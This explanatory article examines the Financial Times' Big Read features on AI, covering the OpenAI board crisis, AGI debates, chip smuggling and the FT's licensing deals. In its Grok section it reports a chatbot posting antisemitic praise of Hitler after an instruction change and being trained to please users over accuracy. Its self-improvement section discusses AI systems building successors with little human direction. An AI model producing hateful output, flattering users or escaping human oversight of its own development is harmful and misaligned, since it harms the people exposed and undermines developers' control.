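# The FT Big Read on artificial intelligence: the Financial Times' long-form reporting on AI labs, chips and policy

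## What the Big Read is and how it covers AI

The Big Read is a series of long reported features in the Financial Times (FT), a London-based business daily. Each feature explains how one subject, such as a bank, a war or a technology, reached its present state and what the people closest to it expect next. The series has covered artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2018. Its AI features deal with the companies that build the leading models, their quarrels over safety, the chips the models run on, government rules, and the very large sums that investors have put into all of this. Most of the text is behind the FT's paywall, but other outlets, including Ars Technica and The Irish Times, reprint some features under licence.

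The FT prints from Monday to Saturday and runs a Big Read on most of those days. Between 16 and 23 May 2026 it ran seven, one for each print day, according to QOSHE, a website that indexes newspaper commentary and features. The subjects were falling birth rates, the Swiss bank UBS, the US vice-president JD Vance, London's economy, a hedge fund manager, European cars made in China, and the effect of AI on company mergers.

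Two or three reporters often work on a Big Read together, sometimes from different cities. The Financial Times has published an audio version, the *FT Big Read* podcast, whose episodes from 2017 to 2019 mostly ran for eleven to seventeen minutes. Its presenters credited three people for a feature on lawyers' pay and two for one on the contest between China and the US over AI. The series had its own editor at the time, Geoff Dyer.

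Each feature opens with a headline and a standfirst, which is a summary of one or two sentences. The headline is often a question. QOSHE's *The Big Read* lists 50 features that the FT published between 19 June and mid-August 2025, and 16 of their headlines are questions, including "Can HSBC cut its way to growth?" and "Is AI hitting a wall?". A question commits the paper to less than a statement would, but the standfirst usually shows which way the feature leans. In the standfirst to "Is AI hitting a wall?", the FT suggested that progress was slowing.

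The body of a Big Read quotes people from opposing camps. In the UBS feature, the Swiss authorities want tougher capital rules, the bank's executives disagree, and shareholders talk of moving the bank abroad. The AI features do the same. In June 2026, the FT contrasted industry chiefs, who expected AI systems to start building better versions of themselves, with safety experts who thought the world wasn't ready for it. Such a feature is a good way to learn which positions exist and who holds them, but a weaker guide to which is right, because reporters who want to be fair to both sides tend to give them similar space even when the evidence strongly favors one.

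### How it differs from the rest of the paper

People who cite "the FT" on AI may mean any of half a dozen kinds of article, and these carry different sorts of authority. (They may even mean another publication, since The Information's *The Big Read*, a series in a US technology title, has the same name and no connection with the FT.)

A news report exists to establish a fact. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, quoted the figures from one such FT story. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had reached annualised revenue of $65bn in July, up from $47bn in May. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had passed $40bn. The FT's information came from "people with knowledge of the matter", so readers have to trust the reporters' judgement of unnamed sources. Big Read reporters use unnamed sources too,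 but they depend on them less because much of their material is argument that people are happy to make in public. A Big Read can contain a scoop, a fact that one outlet is the first to report, but it does not need one.

Investigations go further than news reports and take longer. The FT's best-known recent investigation was into Wirecard, a German payments group. Dan McCrum and colleagues began publishing their suspicions of fraud there in January 2019, and German prosecutors and regulators responded by investigating the journalists. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9bn on its books might not exist, and then filed for insolvency. A Big Read on a company seldom tries to prove wrongdoing of this kind.

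The FT publishes opinion under several labels. The FT View is an unsigned editorial that states the newspaper's position. QOSHE credits these pieces to the Editorial Board, including "Three questions AI needs to answer", dated 2 January 2026. The newsroom is independent of that board, so Big Read reporters do not have to follow its line. Lex, a commentary column that dates from 1945, gives investors a verdict on companies and markets. Its longer pieces run as "Lex in depth", and one in March 2026 examined whether the boom in AI data centres would end in a $9tn bust. Signed columns express the views of their writers, who may be FT journalists or outsiders with an interest in the question. FT Magazine, a Saturday supplement founded in 2003, also prints long reported articles, but it favours narrative and photography over the argument between camps usually found in a Big Read.

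The first week of June 2026 shows how these fit together. On 3 June the FT published its Big Read on self-improving AI and a column offering "A guide for the perplexed on AI". On 4 June it published an opinion piece by Javier Milei, the president of Argentina, arguing against early regulation. On 5 June the FT View discussed the ethics of AI. It would be wrong to conclude from Milei's piece alone that the FT itself opposed AI rules.

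### How much of the series is about AI

AI was a regular subject of the Big Read in summer 2025, but far from the dominant one. Of the 50 features in that summer's listing, five are directly about AI. Two more are closely related. One covers robotaxis, which depend on AI but raise mostly commercial questions, and the other covers Europe's reliance on US technology companies. Including them raises the share from 10 to 14 per cent. By comparison, eight of the 50 have Donald Trump's name in the headline or standfirst.

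Three AI features from 2026 can be added. The table gives all ten, with the dates in QOSHE's listings.

| Date | Headline | Relation to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June 2025 | Why Big Tech cannot agree on artificial general intelligence | Direct |
| 12 July 2025 | How Elon Musk's rogue Grok chatbot became a cautionary AI tale | Direct |
| 18 July 2025 | Chatbots in the classroom: how AI is reshaping higher education | Direct |
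| 21 July 2025 | Can Europe break free of American tech supremacy? | Close |
| 24 July 2025 | What will it take for robotaxis to go global? | Close |
| 15 August 2025 | Is AI hitting a wall? | Direct |
| Mid-August 2025 | Does HR still need humans? | Direct |
| 3 April 2026 | Investors are betting on AI chaos. History suggests otherwise | Direct |
| 23 May 2026 | How AI has changed M&A | Direct |
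| 3 June 2026 | Can we trust AI to build a better version of itself? | Direct |

These numbers are rough because QOSHE, a third party, may have missed features, and a single summer may not be typical. The share can fall much lower. A copy of the FT's own series page, *The Big Read*, from about March 2025 has 25 standfirsts, and AI appears in none of them, although one about a Chinese technology group pulling ahead in a "fiercely competitive sector" may well introduce an AI story.

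The 2026 figures are even harder to turn into a share. The April and June features come from QOSHE's *Artificial Intelligence*, a listing of FT pieces with that subject tag. It omits the feature on mergers, which the FT filed under "Mergers & Acquisitions", so it probably omits other AI features filed under other tags. The listing also stops on 17 June 2026, and open listings show no AI feature with the Big Read label for July to December 2026. This is much more likely to reflect incomplete indexes than a change in the FT's coverage, since the paper was still reporting closely on AI companies in August.

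The tagged listing is more useful for showing what commentary the FT publishes alongside its Big Reads. It has 44 entries between 4 March and 17 June 2026. Two are Big Reads, seven are FT Views and one is a Lex in depth. The other 34 have no label, and nearly all are opinion columns. QOSHE collects commentary and leaves out ordinary news, so the listing doesn't show the balance of the whole paper. But somebody who follows the FT on AI through its columns and longer pieces will find many opinion pieces for each reported feature.

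The Big Read covers AI mainly as something that affects companies and markets, as one would expect of a business newspaper. Of the eight features in the table that are directly about AI, three are about personnel departments, investors and dealmaking. Only two, on Grok and on self-improvement, have standfirsts that focus on the technology's dangers.

### Who writes the AI features

The same few journalists often work on these pieces. The Financial Times calls Melissa Heikkilä its AI correspondent in a video headline. Cristina Criddle has covered technology companies from San Francisco, and George Hammond has covered start-ups and venture capital there. Tim Bradshaw is a global technology correspondent. Richard Waters, for many years the paper's West Coast editor, was the earliest of the group to work on AI Big Reads. He worked on at least three in 2018, about the US-China contest, cooperation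 between people and machines, and China's transfer of civilian technology to its army. John Thornhill, the innovation editor, also writes a column, so readers need to check the label on his pieces to tell whether they are reporting or opinion.

The mix of reporters' jobs affects what gets printed. Correspondents who cover venture capital and large technology companies talk every week to founders, executives and investors, who are therefore easy to reach for a quotation. These correspondents have less routine contact with academic researchers and safety specialists, and have to seek them out.

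### Ownership, readers and the agreement with OpenAI

Nikkei, a Japanese media company, has owned the FT since 2015, when it bought the paper from the publisher Pearson for £844mn. The FT depends largely on subscriptions. It had about 1.3mn subscribers in 2023, 1.2mn of them digital, while print circulation was roughly 105,000 in September 2025. Many readers work in finance. In one survey, 36 per cent of senior decision makers at the world's largest financial institutions read the FT, more than read any rival. Such readers have money at stake in AI as shareholders, lenders or customers, and they want to know whether the spending will pay off. Their interest probably influences the choice of subjects more than the owner's wishes do.

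The FT also sells its journalism to AI companies. On 29 April 2024 it announced a "strategic partnership and licensing agreement" with OpenAI. *FT becomes first UK newsbrand to announce licensing deal with OpenAI* (Tobitt, 2024) reports that it was the first major British news publisher to do so. OpenAI's *We're bringing the Financial Times' world-class journalism to ChatGPT* (2024) reprints the FT's announcement, with a statement from an executive at each company. The agreement lets ChatGPT show users selected summaries and quotations from FT articles, with attribution and links, and lets OpenAI use FT journalism to improve its models. The two companies also agreed to develop AI products for FT readers. Earlier that year the FT had bought access to ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version, for all its employees, so FT reporters who cover OpenAI work for one of its customers.

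Other accounts were more direct than the phrase "improve its models". The Benton Institute's *The Financial Times and OpenAI strike content licensing deal* (2024), a summary of the FT's news story, describes a deal to train AI models on the archive. According to Nieman Lab's *The Financial Times inks new licensing deal with OpenAI* (2024), ChatGPT can also draw on the FT's published stories in real time when answering users' questions. TechCrunch understood that the licence was non-exclusive and that OpenAI would take no stake in the FT. Neither party disclosed the price or, as Mobile World Live noted, the length of the agreement.

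Google has joined OpenAI in licensing FT journalism. Jon Slade, John Ridding's successor as the FT's chief executive, told a conference on 11 February 2026 that Google would use it for a series of AI pilot projects (Press Gazette, 2026). *FT signs AI deal with Google* (Roush, 2026) groups this with other deals that apparently bring publishers cash.

The usual remedy for this concern is disclosure inside the article. The Next Web's *OpenAI to train LLMs on Financial Times content* (2024), which covered the agreement, included a "full disclosure" that the FT owned the site. With a similar line in a feature about OpenAI, readers would at least know that money passes between OpenAI and the FT, and could not later complain that the paper hid it.

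The FT's disclosure of its contract with OpenAI gives no price or end date, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the incentive is. A fixed fee that runs for years gives the FT little reason to soften any single article, while a large contract close to renewal gives it more. Readers also cannot tell from the disclosure which features editors never commissioned, or whether reporters were harsher on OpenAI to prove their independence. The disclosure is most likely to appear in articles about OpenAI, though the FT has the same interest when it covers OpenAI's competitors.

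The limited evidence available does not suggest that the FT favours OpenAI in its coverage. More than a year into the agreement, the standfirst of "Is AI hitting a wall?" called OpenAI's newest model "underwhelming". This single feature rules out the crude theory that the licence bought friendly treatment, but not a subtler effect.

The FT is itself a party to the dispute over copyright. It belongs to SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights), a coalition with the BBC, Sky News, the Guardian and the Daily Telegraph that wants common technical standards and licensing frameworks for AI developers' use of journalism, according to *Copyright owners v AI developers* (2026), a review by the law firm Lewis Silkin. In March 2026 the FT's opinion pages carried a proposal by the head of Mistral, a French AI company, for a levy on AI companies in Europe to support copyright holders, of which the FT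 is one. Readers should allow for the paper's own interest in any article on AI and copyright, whichever company it covers, and a sentence about OpenAI would not be sufficient disclosure.

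## How the series reports AI labs and their safety disputes

Four features the FT published between November 2023 and June 2026 show how its reporters handle arguments about AI safety. They cover the attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive, the meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a scandal at Elon Musk's company xAI, and the prospect of AI that builds better AI. The last three ran as Big Reads. Freely available copies of the first don't have that label, although it is as long as a Big Read and structured like one.

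### OpenAI and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 and took him back four days later. Richard Waters and John Thornhill wrote *OpenAI and the rift at the heart of Silicon Valley* that same week, five months before the FT licensed its journalism to OpenAI. They begin with a contradiction in Altman, who had spent the year touring the world to promote AI to heads of state but had also warned that the systems OpenAI was racing to build might lead to human extinction.

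Waters and Thornhill argue that two sets of beliefs had collided inside OpenAI. One was Silicon Valley's usual optimism that enough venture capital and ambition can make almost any disruptive idea succeed. The other was long-termism, the view that decisions today must take account of people in the far future, so preventing extinction matters a great deal. OpenAI began in 2015 with a mission to build humanlike AI safely. Its researchers' main method was to make language models ever larger, which was expensive. In 2019 OpenAI took $1bn from Microsoft and set up a commercial subsidiary, but left a non-profit board in charge. By late 2023 Microsoft had committed $13bn. When the board fired Altman, 747 of 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the directors reinstated him.

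Most of the people the two reporters quote at length are worried about the risks of AI. They include the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the philosopher Toby Ord. The reporters disclose that Ord sat on an advisory board with two of the directors who had voted Altman out. On the other side, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the FT that smarter machines would stay under human control. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen appears only through an essay he had written in June. An unnamed investor says Altman is sincere about the risks. Neither Altman nor the directors explain what happened.

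The reporters leave open whether the crisis came from a flaw in OpenAI's design or from a division running through the whole industry, though their headline suggests the division. Waters and Thornhill explain why the board lost much better than why it acted, and their evidence that safety caused the dismissal is thin. The board's only stated reason was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. The feature's strongest evidence is a paper co-written by one of the directors, Helen Toner, which criticised OpenAI for releasing ChatGPT without detailed safety testing. The paper shows that Toner and Altman disagreed, but not that the disagreement led to his dismissal. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of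 development. OpenAI's own board had commissioned the review, so it isn't conclusive.

### What AGI means

The 2023 feature defines AGI simply as "human-level machine intelligence" and describes many experts watching nervously for its approach. By 2025 the FT was examining the term itself, with Heikkilä asking in *Why Big Tech cannot agree on artificial general intelligence* whether AGI is a scientific goal or a marketing buzzword.

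The view that AGI is a "buzzword" had recent academic support. *Position* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argued that focusing on an idea as contested as AGI makes it harder for AI researchers to choose good goals. One of the paper's 16 authors, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also gave the FT an interview. Slashdot's *AI Ethics Pioneer Calls Artificial General Intelligence 'Just Vibes and Snake Oil'* reproduces its main points. Mitchell argues that neither "general" nor "intelligence" has a clear definition in AI, so people who talk about AGI seem to agree when they don't, and a company can present almost any project as a step towards it.

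Executives have used the term AGI loosely enough to give Mitchell's complaint some support. Goldman (2025) collected examples in *硅谷风向突变*, an article for the Chinese edition of Fortune. Musk had said AGI might arrive in 2025 or 2026. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by August he thought the term had little practical meaning. This looks like marketing, although a scientist might also abandon a term that had become too vague to guide any work.

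Treating AGI as either a "goal" or a "buzzword" omits its use at the time as a condition in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. If OpenAI's board declared that it had reached AGI, Microsoft would lose rights to later technology. That clause gave the two companies good commercial reasons to disagree about the definition, whatever their scientists believed.

The vagueness matters for safety too. Nobody can check a warning that AGI is near without first agreeing what would count as AGI.

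### Grok and the missing tests

The Grok feature has better evidence because it covers something that had already happened. The FT ran it on 12 July 2025, and The Irish Times' *How Elon Musk’s rogue Grok chatbot became a cautionary AI tale* (2025) is a licensed copy. Musk had announced an upgrade to Grok, the xAI chatbot that answers users on his social network X. Within days it was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". The reporters wanted to know why this happened and how it would hurt Musk.

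The reporters explain several possible causes of Grok's offensive posts. Developers train chatbots on huge quantities of internet text, which include hate speech, and Grok could also draw on everything posted on X. Developers then adjust the model using human ratings (a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down), which can teach it to please users at the expense of accuracy. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please. Developers also give the chatbot standing instructions, called prompts. Shortly before the offensive posts began, someone at xAI had added an instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The reporters found that xAI had since removed it, but said the exact cause was unclear.

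Some of their sources thought the problems were normal for a new product. Katie Harbath, a technology consultant, said Musk was known for releasing things early and changing them after complaints. Others thought the episode showed recklessness. A former xAI employee said staff were forcing Grok towards a particular view without enough safety testing, probably under pressure from Musk. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said regression testing, which reruns old checks after each change to catch unexpected effects, can prevent such errors. The feature is closer to the critics' view, but most of the consequences it describes are commercial and legal. Advertisers told the FT the episode would make them less willing to return to X, and EU law allows fines of up to 6 per cent of global turnover for failing to curb illegal content.

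xAI's response fits this account fairly well. According to Gizmodo, the company removed the problematic instructions, ran simulations to see whether the behaviour would recur, and promised to publish the prompt. The claim that xAI had tested too little is less well supported, because it depends on one unnamed former employee and a law professor outside the company. The reporters quote no independent safety researcher and do not compare xAI's testing with its rivals', so readers learn that Grok failed badly but cannot tell whether xAI was unusually careless or just unlucky.

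### Chiefs and experts on self-improving AI

The argument about AGI gave way to one about recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one with little or no human input. When OpenAI published two pieces on the subject in September 2026, Willison (2026) joked that it was "their new AGI". Researchers can measure parts of recursive self-improvement, which gives the term an advantage over AGI.

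The FT's feature on AI self-improvement, "Can we trust AI to build a better version of itself?", appeared on 3 June 2026. According to the standfirst, as listed on QOSHE, industry chiefs say that self-improvement is approaching and safety experts say that "we're not ready". The article is paywalled, so many people will have seen only the standfirst. Both statements can be true, although they sound like a disagreement. The chiefs' claim depends on how much AI research AI systems can already do, and the experts' claim depends on how well developers can control such systems and how quickly governments could respond.

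Some of the relevant figures came out a day later in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, one of the company's founders. The paper followed Anthropic's promise, reported in May by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), to publish more detail on how AI was speeding up its own work. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The table gives some of the other results, with Anthropic's qualifications.

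| What Anthropic measured | Result | Anthropic's qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | Almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
| Researchers' estimates of their output with AI, against none (130 staff, March 2026) | Median of about 4 times | The true gain was probably somewhat lower |
| Speeding up the code that trains a small model | About 52 times faster in April 2026, against 3 times in May 2025 | Depends on how slow the starting code is; not a real-world training speed-up |
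| Progress on an open problem in AI safety | AI agents closed 97% of a performance gap; two people closed 23% in about a week | People chose the problem and the scoring; the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models |
| Whether Claude proposed a better next research step than a person had taken | Yes in 64% of 129 cases | Anthropic picked cases where the person's step was weak; where it was strong, Claude's was better only about 20% of the time |

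The last row is the most informative about self-improvement. To build its successor alone, an AI system must decide which experiments are worth running, and Anthropic concedes that Claude is still much weaker at choosing goals than at carrying them out. Turing Post, a newsletter on AI, usefully separates three claims: that a model has helped to develop AI, for example by writing a good training script; that this help makes the next round of development more effective; and that the process can continue without people directing it. Each claim requires more evidence than the one before.

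By that standard, Anthropic's figures are good evidence that AI helps with AI research. They are weaker evidence that the gains compound, because speeding up one stage can create a backlog at another. This had already happened at Anthropic, where Claude produced code faster than people could review it. The figures do not show that Claude can run the whole process, and Anthropic wrote that full self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable.

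There are further reasons to discount the figures. Nearly all of them come from Anthropic itself, and a copy of Claude judged two of the tests. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic, then worth almost $1tn, was preparing to go public when it issued its warning. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported doubts from people outside the company.

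But the account also puts Anthropic on both sides of the FT's standfirst. Favaro and Clark wrote that self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for, and that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

### How the dispute has moved

Since June the debate has been more about who should slow down, and when, than about whether self-improvement is coming. On 8 June the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, welcomed Anthropic's warning. In September executives and outside scientists increasingly said the same things. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged the industry to slow down, according to the OECD's *Warnings of AI Recursive Self-Improvement and Calls for Caution* (2026). In *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026)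 reported a joint warning from AI pioneers and executives.

Companies kept building anyway, and the campaigners became less patient. On 28 September, Brakel (2026) called in *Statement* for pressure on companies to limit self-improvement immediately. In October, Perrigo (2026) described in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* how OpenAI and Anthropic were working towards the technology they had warned about. By 18 November, the Future of Life Institute, which had welcomed Anthropic's warning, was attacking the company in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

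Favaro and Clark had argued in June that one company stopping alone would accomplish much less than several stopping together. A single laboratory could pause immediately, but the main effect would be to put another laboratory in the lead. They wrote that a meaningful pause would need well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with agreed rules on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

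### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic is at the centre of this dispute, but QOSHE's listings for summer 2025 and for March to June 2026 contain no Big Read devoted to Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The listings have gaps, so one may exist. The 2023 article briefly mentions both companies as examples of other attempts to protect safety from commercial pressure. Anthropic let an independent trust appoint some of its directors, and DeepMind's founders fought for more independence within Google.

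The FT's fullest open treatment of Anthropic is the FT Tech Tonic podcast episode *AI Labs* (6 May 2026). Murad Ahmed, the technology news editor, asks Cristina Criddle and John Thornhill whether the company really is the "good guy" of AI. Thornhill, who co-wrote the OpenAI feature, gives a similar account of Anthropic, saying it began with a noble purpose but becomes more like a normal company with each new shareholder. Criddle says its annual revenue grew from about $100mn in 2023 to nearly $10bn in 2025.

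They also discuss Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Critics called this a marketing ploy. Criddle thought the ability to exploit flaws was a real advance, but said an earlier, publicly available Anthropic model could do much of the same work. Thornhill had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the accusation, and Amodei laughed. Thornhill thought frightening people was a peculiar way to sell a product. The two reporters judge the evidence more openly in conversation than the Big Read format usually allows.

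### Does the framing help?

There are good reasons to present lab executives' views alongside those of experts who disagree. Executives see unpublished results, which gives their forecasts information that outsiders lack, but they also benefit when investors are excited. Readers who know the speaker's job can allow for both. Reporters cannot run the experiments themselves, and on a question as unsettled as AI self-improvement, it is better to report who disagrees than to declare one side right.

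But the labels give readers very little idea of how strong either side's evidence is. A "chief" may have years of internal measurements or only a hunch. "Expert" is no more precise, and many safety experts work for the chiefs. The labels also suggest that the two groups hold opposite views, which was doubtful on 3 June and plainly wrong by September. Readers would have learned more from a sentence on how much AI research AI systems could already do and who had measured it.

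The contrast between mission and money explains more. It accounts for the outcome at OpenAI in 2023, when the people who supplied the capital and labour could overrule the people responsible for the mission. Readers can also sensibly apply it to any company that advertises its caution.

The contrast between mission and money fits other cases badly. In January Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's attention to safety had helped it win large customers, because the work that guards against catastrophe also makes models more reliable. In that case, the mission brought in money. At xAI, advertisers who wanted more restraint threatened revenue, while the former employee blamed the weak testing on Musk's wish to push Grok towards a particular view. Anthropic put its federal contracts at risk when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous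 weapons. It did put mission before money there, but the main dispute was about whether a company may set limits on an elected government.

People also have reasons other than money for building a technology they fear. In 2023, Russell told Waters and Thornhill that one is the "sense of power and destiny" that comes with changing the future. Clune, a researcher, argues in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that the benefits should outweigh the harms, and that careful people ought to be involved because somebody will build self-improving AI anyway. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, asked the FT's 2023 question again almost three years later and suggested that misconceptions about China might be part of the answer.

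Rivalry probably explains more than greed does. Favaro and Clark argue that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it merely let the least cautious developers catch up, and that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. A laboratory with no shareholders would face the same problem. People also disagree about the technical question of whether a system is aligned well enough (that is, whether it pursues the aims its developers intend), and they would still disagree if none of them stood to profit. The AI researcher David Krueger told Fortune (2026) in July that it would be "insane" to hand control to a self-improving system that was not clearly aligned.

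### Where the paper takes a side

The FT View does take positions on AI regulation. On 17 April 2026, in "The risks of Mythos are no myth", it argued that America relied too much on the AI industry to police itself. On 27 May it called a proposed White House order on testing the most advanced models "a significant first step". On 16 June it criticised the same White House for "capricious" and opaque controls on Anthropic. These positions are consistent with wanting governments to supervise AI companies through rules that everyone can see.

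The editorials judge what governments should do, not how close self-improvement is. On 5 June, two days after the Big Read, the FT View discussed the ethics of AI largely as a problem of managing uncertainty. Compulsory tests are worth having whether the danger is two years away or ten, but slowing the whole industry has drawbacks, so calling for it requires more confidence that the danger is near. Martin Wolf, the FT's chief economics commentator, called for such a slowdown in a signed column in September, which The Irish Times reprinted as *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026). He accepted that slowing innovation would be practically and politically hard, but thought it right.

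## Nvidia chips, export controls and regulation: where the scoops came from

On 24 July 2025 the FT reporters Zijing Wu and Eleanor Olcott revealed that at least $1bn of Nvidia's restricted AI processors had reached China in three months. US export controls, which limit the chips and chipmaking tools companies may sell abroad, are meant to prevent this. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, said it had no evidence of smuggling. In December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate that he now believed smuggling was happening.

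### How the reporters arrived at $1bn

The US began restricting exports of AI chips to China in 2022. Nvidia responded by selling weaker chips that complied with the rules, such as the H20, but the Trump administration restricted the H20 too in April 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) recounts that in May several Chinese distributors began selling Nvidia's more powerful B200 to suppliers of data centres that serve Chinese AI groups. The April rules mattered because they removed the legal alternative to the B200, which was already illegal to sell in China.

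Notebookcheck points out that OpenAI, Google and Meta use the B200 to train their advanced models. Chinese buyers could get it in a ready-built rack of eight processors, with supporting components and software.

Wu and Olcott relied on dozens of sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. They also found sellers advertising racks on Chinese social media. According to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*, the boxes had the logos of Supermicro, a US server maker, and its Taiwanese competitor Asus.

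One seller, an Anhui company trading as Gate of the Era, had existed only since February, yet Notebookcheck reports an estimate that it had sold about $400m of hardware. Fudzilla reports that when FT reporters went looking for the company, nobody had moved into its new headquarters, in a government-run industrial park for cryptography, and an unconnected property firm occupied its old address. The company's website had listed the cloud businesses of Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance as partners. ByteDance's logo disappeared after the FT asked about it, and ByteDance's cloud unit denied any part in buying Nvidia chips.

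The $1bn is a minimum estimate of the value of shipments under the contracts that the reporters saw. It excludes deals whose paperwork they didn't see, chips smuggled before or after those three months, and chips in other countries that Chinese developers use over the internet. It may also depend heavily on one seller, since $400m is two-fifths of the minimum. For comparison, Nvidia sold $17.1bn of AI chips in China in its 2025 financial year, according to the Financial Times' *Huawei’s AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China*. That is about $4.3bn every three months, so the black market that Wu and Olcott measured was roughly a quarter the size of the legal trade before the H20 ban.

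Supermicro and Asus said they did not know how their products had got there, and the FT did not accuse them or Nvidia of involvement. PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion* quotes the FT as saying there was no evidence that Nvidia was involved or knew. Singh's Reuters story from the same day, *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs*, noted that the agency could not independently verify the findings.

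Other outlets reported chip smuggling before the FT. Epoch AI, a research group, credits the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and The Information with finding widespread evidence of it in 2024. Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry*, in The Information, described how an electric appliance company had ordered 300 servers containing Nvidia's H100 chips for $120m. For the FT, Wu and Olcott added a total for the smuggling and reported that smugglers were already supplying one of Nvidia's best current chips.

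### Huang's denials and his reversal

Huang had dismissed the idea that Nvidia's chips were being diverted to China two months before the FT's report. Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China* (17 May 2025) reported his view that the hardware was too large to smuggle easily and that customers monitored themselves. In the version Fortune carried, he said "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and added that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons.

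This was a poor argument even then. Smugglers could sell the much smaller eight-chip racks, and a company could ship a two-ton machine openly to Thailand or Malaysia before someone else sent it on to China. Sellers in China also advertised the two-ton systems, though TweakTown's *NVIDIA GB200 AI servers smuggled into China, despite their two-ton weight* says the FT did not verify those offers.

In July Nvidia repeated to the FT that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". It added that data centres built from smuggled products were "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because it services only authorised products.

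US prosecutors then produced evidence of their own. In March 2026 they brought a smuggling case against several people at Supermicro, including a co-founder, and the company's shares fell 33 per cent in a day. Fortune (2026) reported that the indictment did not name Supermicro, which said it was cooperating. In May, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) traced the trade through the smugglers' messages. That month Taiwanese prosecutors began the island's first formal crackdown on illicit AI hardware exports, and Huang publicly urged Supermicro to tighten its compliance, according to Techstrong.it.

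On 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public acknowledgement of something he had long denied.

Huang's evidence about one customer casts doubt on the earlier denials. He said he had learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later discovered that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in its data centres, and in June 2025 put the company on a "no-sell" list. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. So when Nvidia told the FT in July that it had no evidence of diversion, it had already stopped selling to a customer under investigation for it. The statement may have been literally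 true, since a suspicion isn't proof, but it left readers with the wrong impression.

Huang maintains that Nvidia has followed the export rules and cannot control what happens to its chips further along the supply chain, which he called "very complicated", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that he also said the company was working to strengthen its safeguards. In her opening statement, reproduced in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying repeatedly to the public and to investors. Other senators wanted to subpoena Nvidia's board. Two days before the hearing, Huang had answered House investigators in private for more than 11 hours. By the committees'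 count, he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026).

The FT's report has therefore held up well on its main point, that restricted Nvidia chips were reaching China and the company's denials were unreliable. The $1bn estimate has less support, because Huang gave the senators no figure that would confirm it, and the prosecutions concern particular defendants, not the market that Wu and Olcott tried to measure.

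### Whether scoops appear in the Big Read

The smuggling report almost certainly did not run as a Big Read. QOSHE lists two Big Reads for 24 July 2025, one on robotaxis and one on the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and none on smuggled chips that summer. PC Gamer called the report an investigation, which fits its aim of establishing a fact that the companies involved denied.

Other FT exclusives on AI mostly fit the same pattern. In spring 2026, the FT published a short news report that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics group, expected its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5bn in 2025 to about $12bn in 2026. The report led with that forecast, its one new figure, and attributed it to two people with knowledge of the matter. An exclusive from August 2023 put Chinese technology companies' orders for Nvidia chips at $5bn. Quartz calls it only a "report", so it is unclear whether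 it carried the Big Read label, but its finding is also a single figure that didn't need a long feature.

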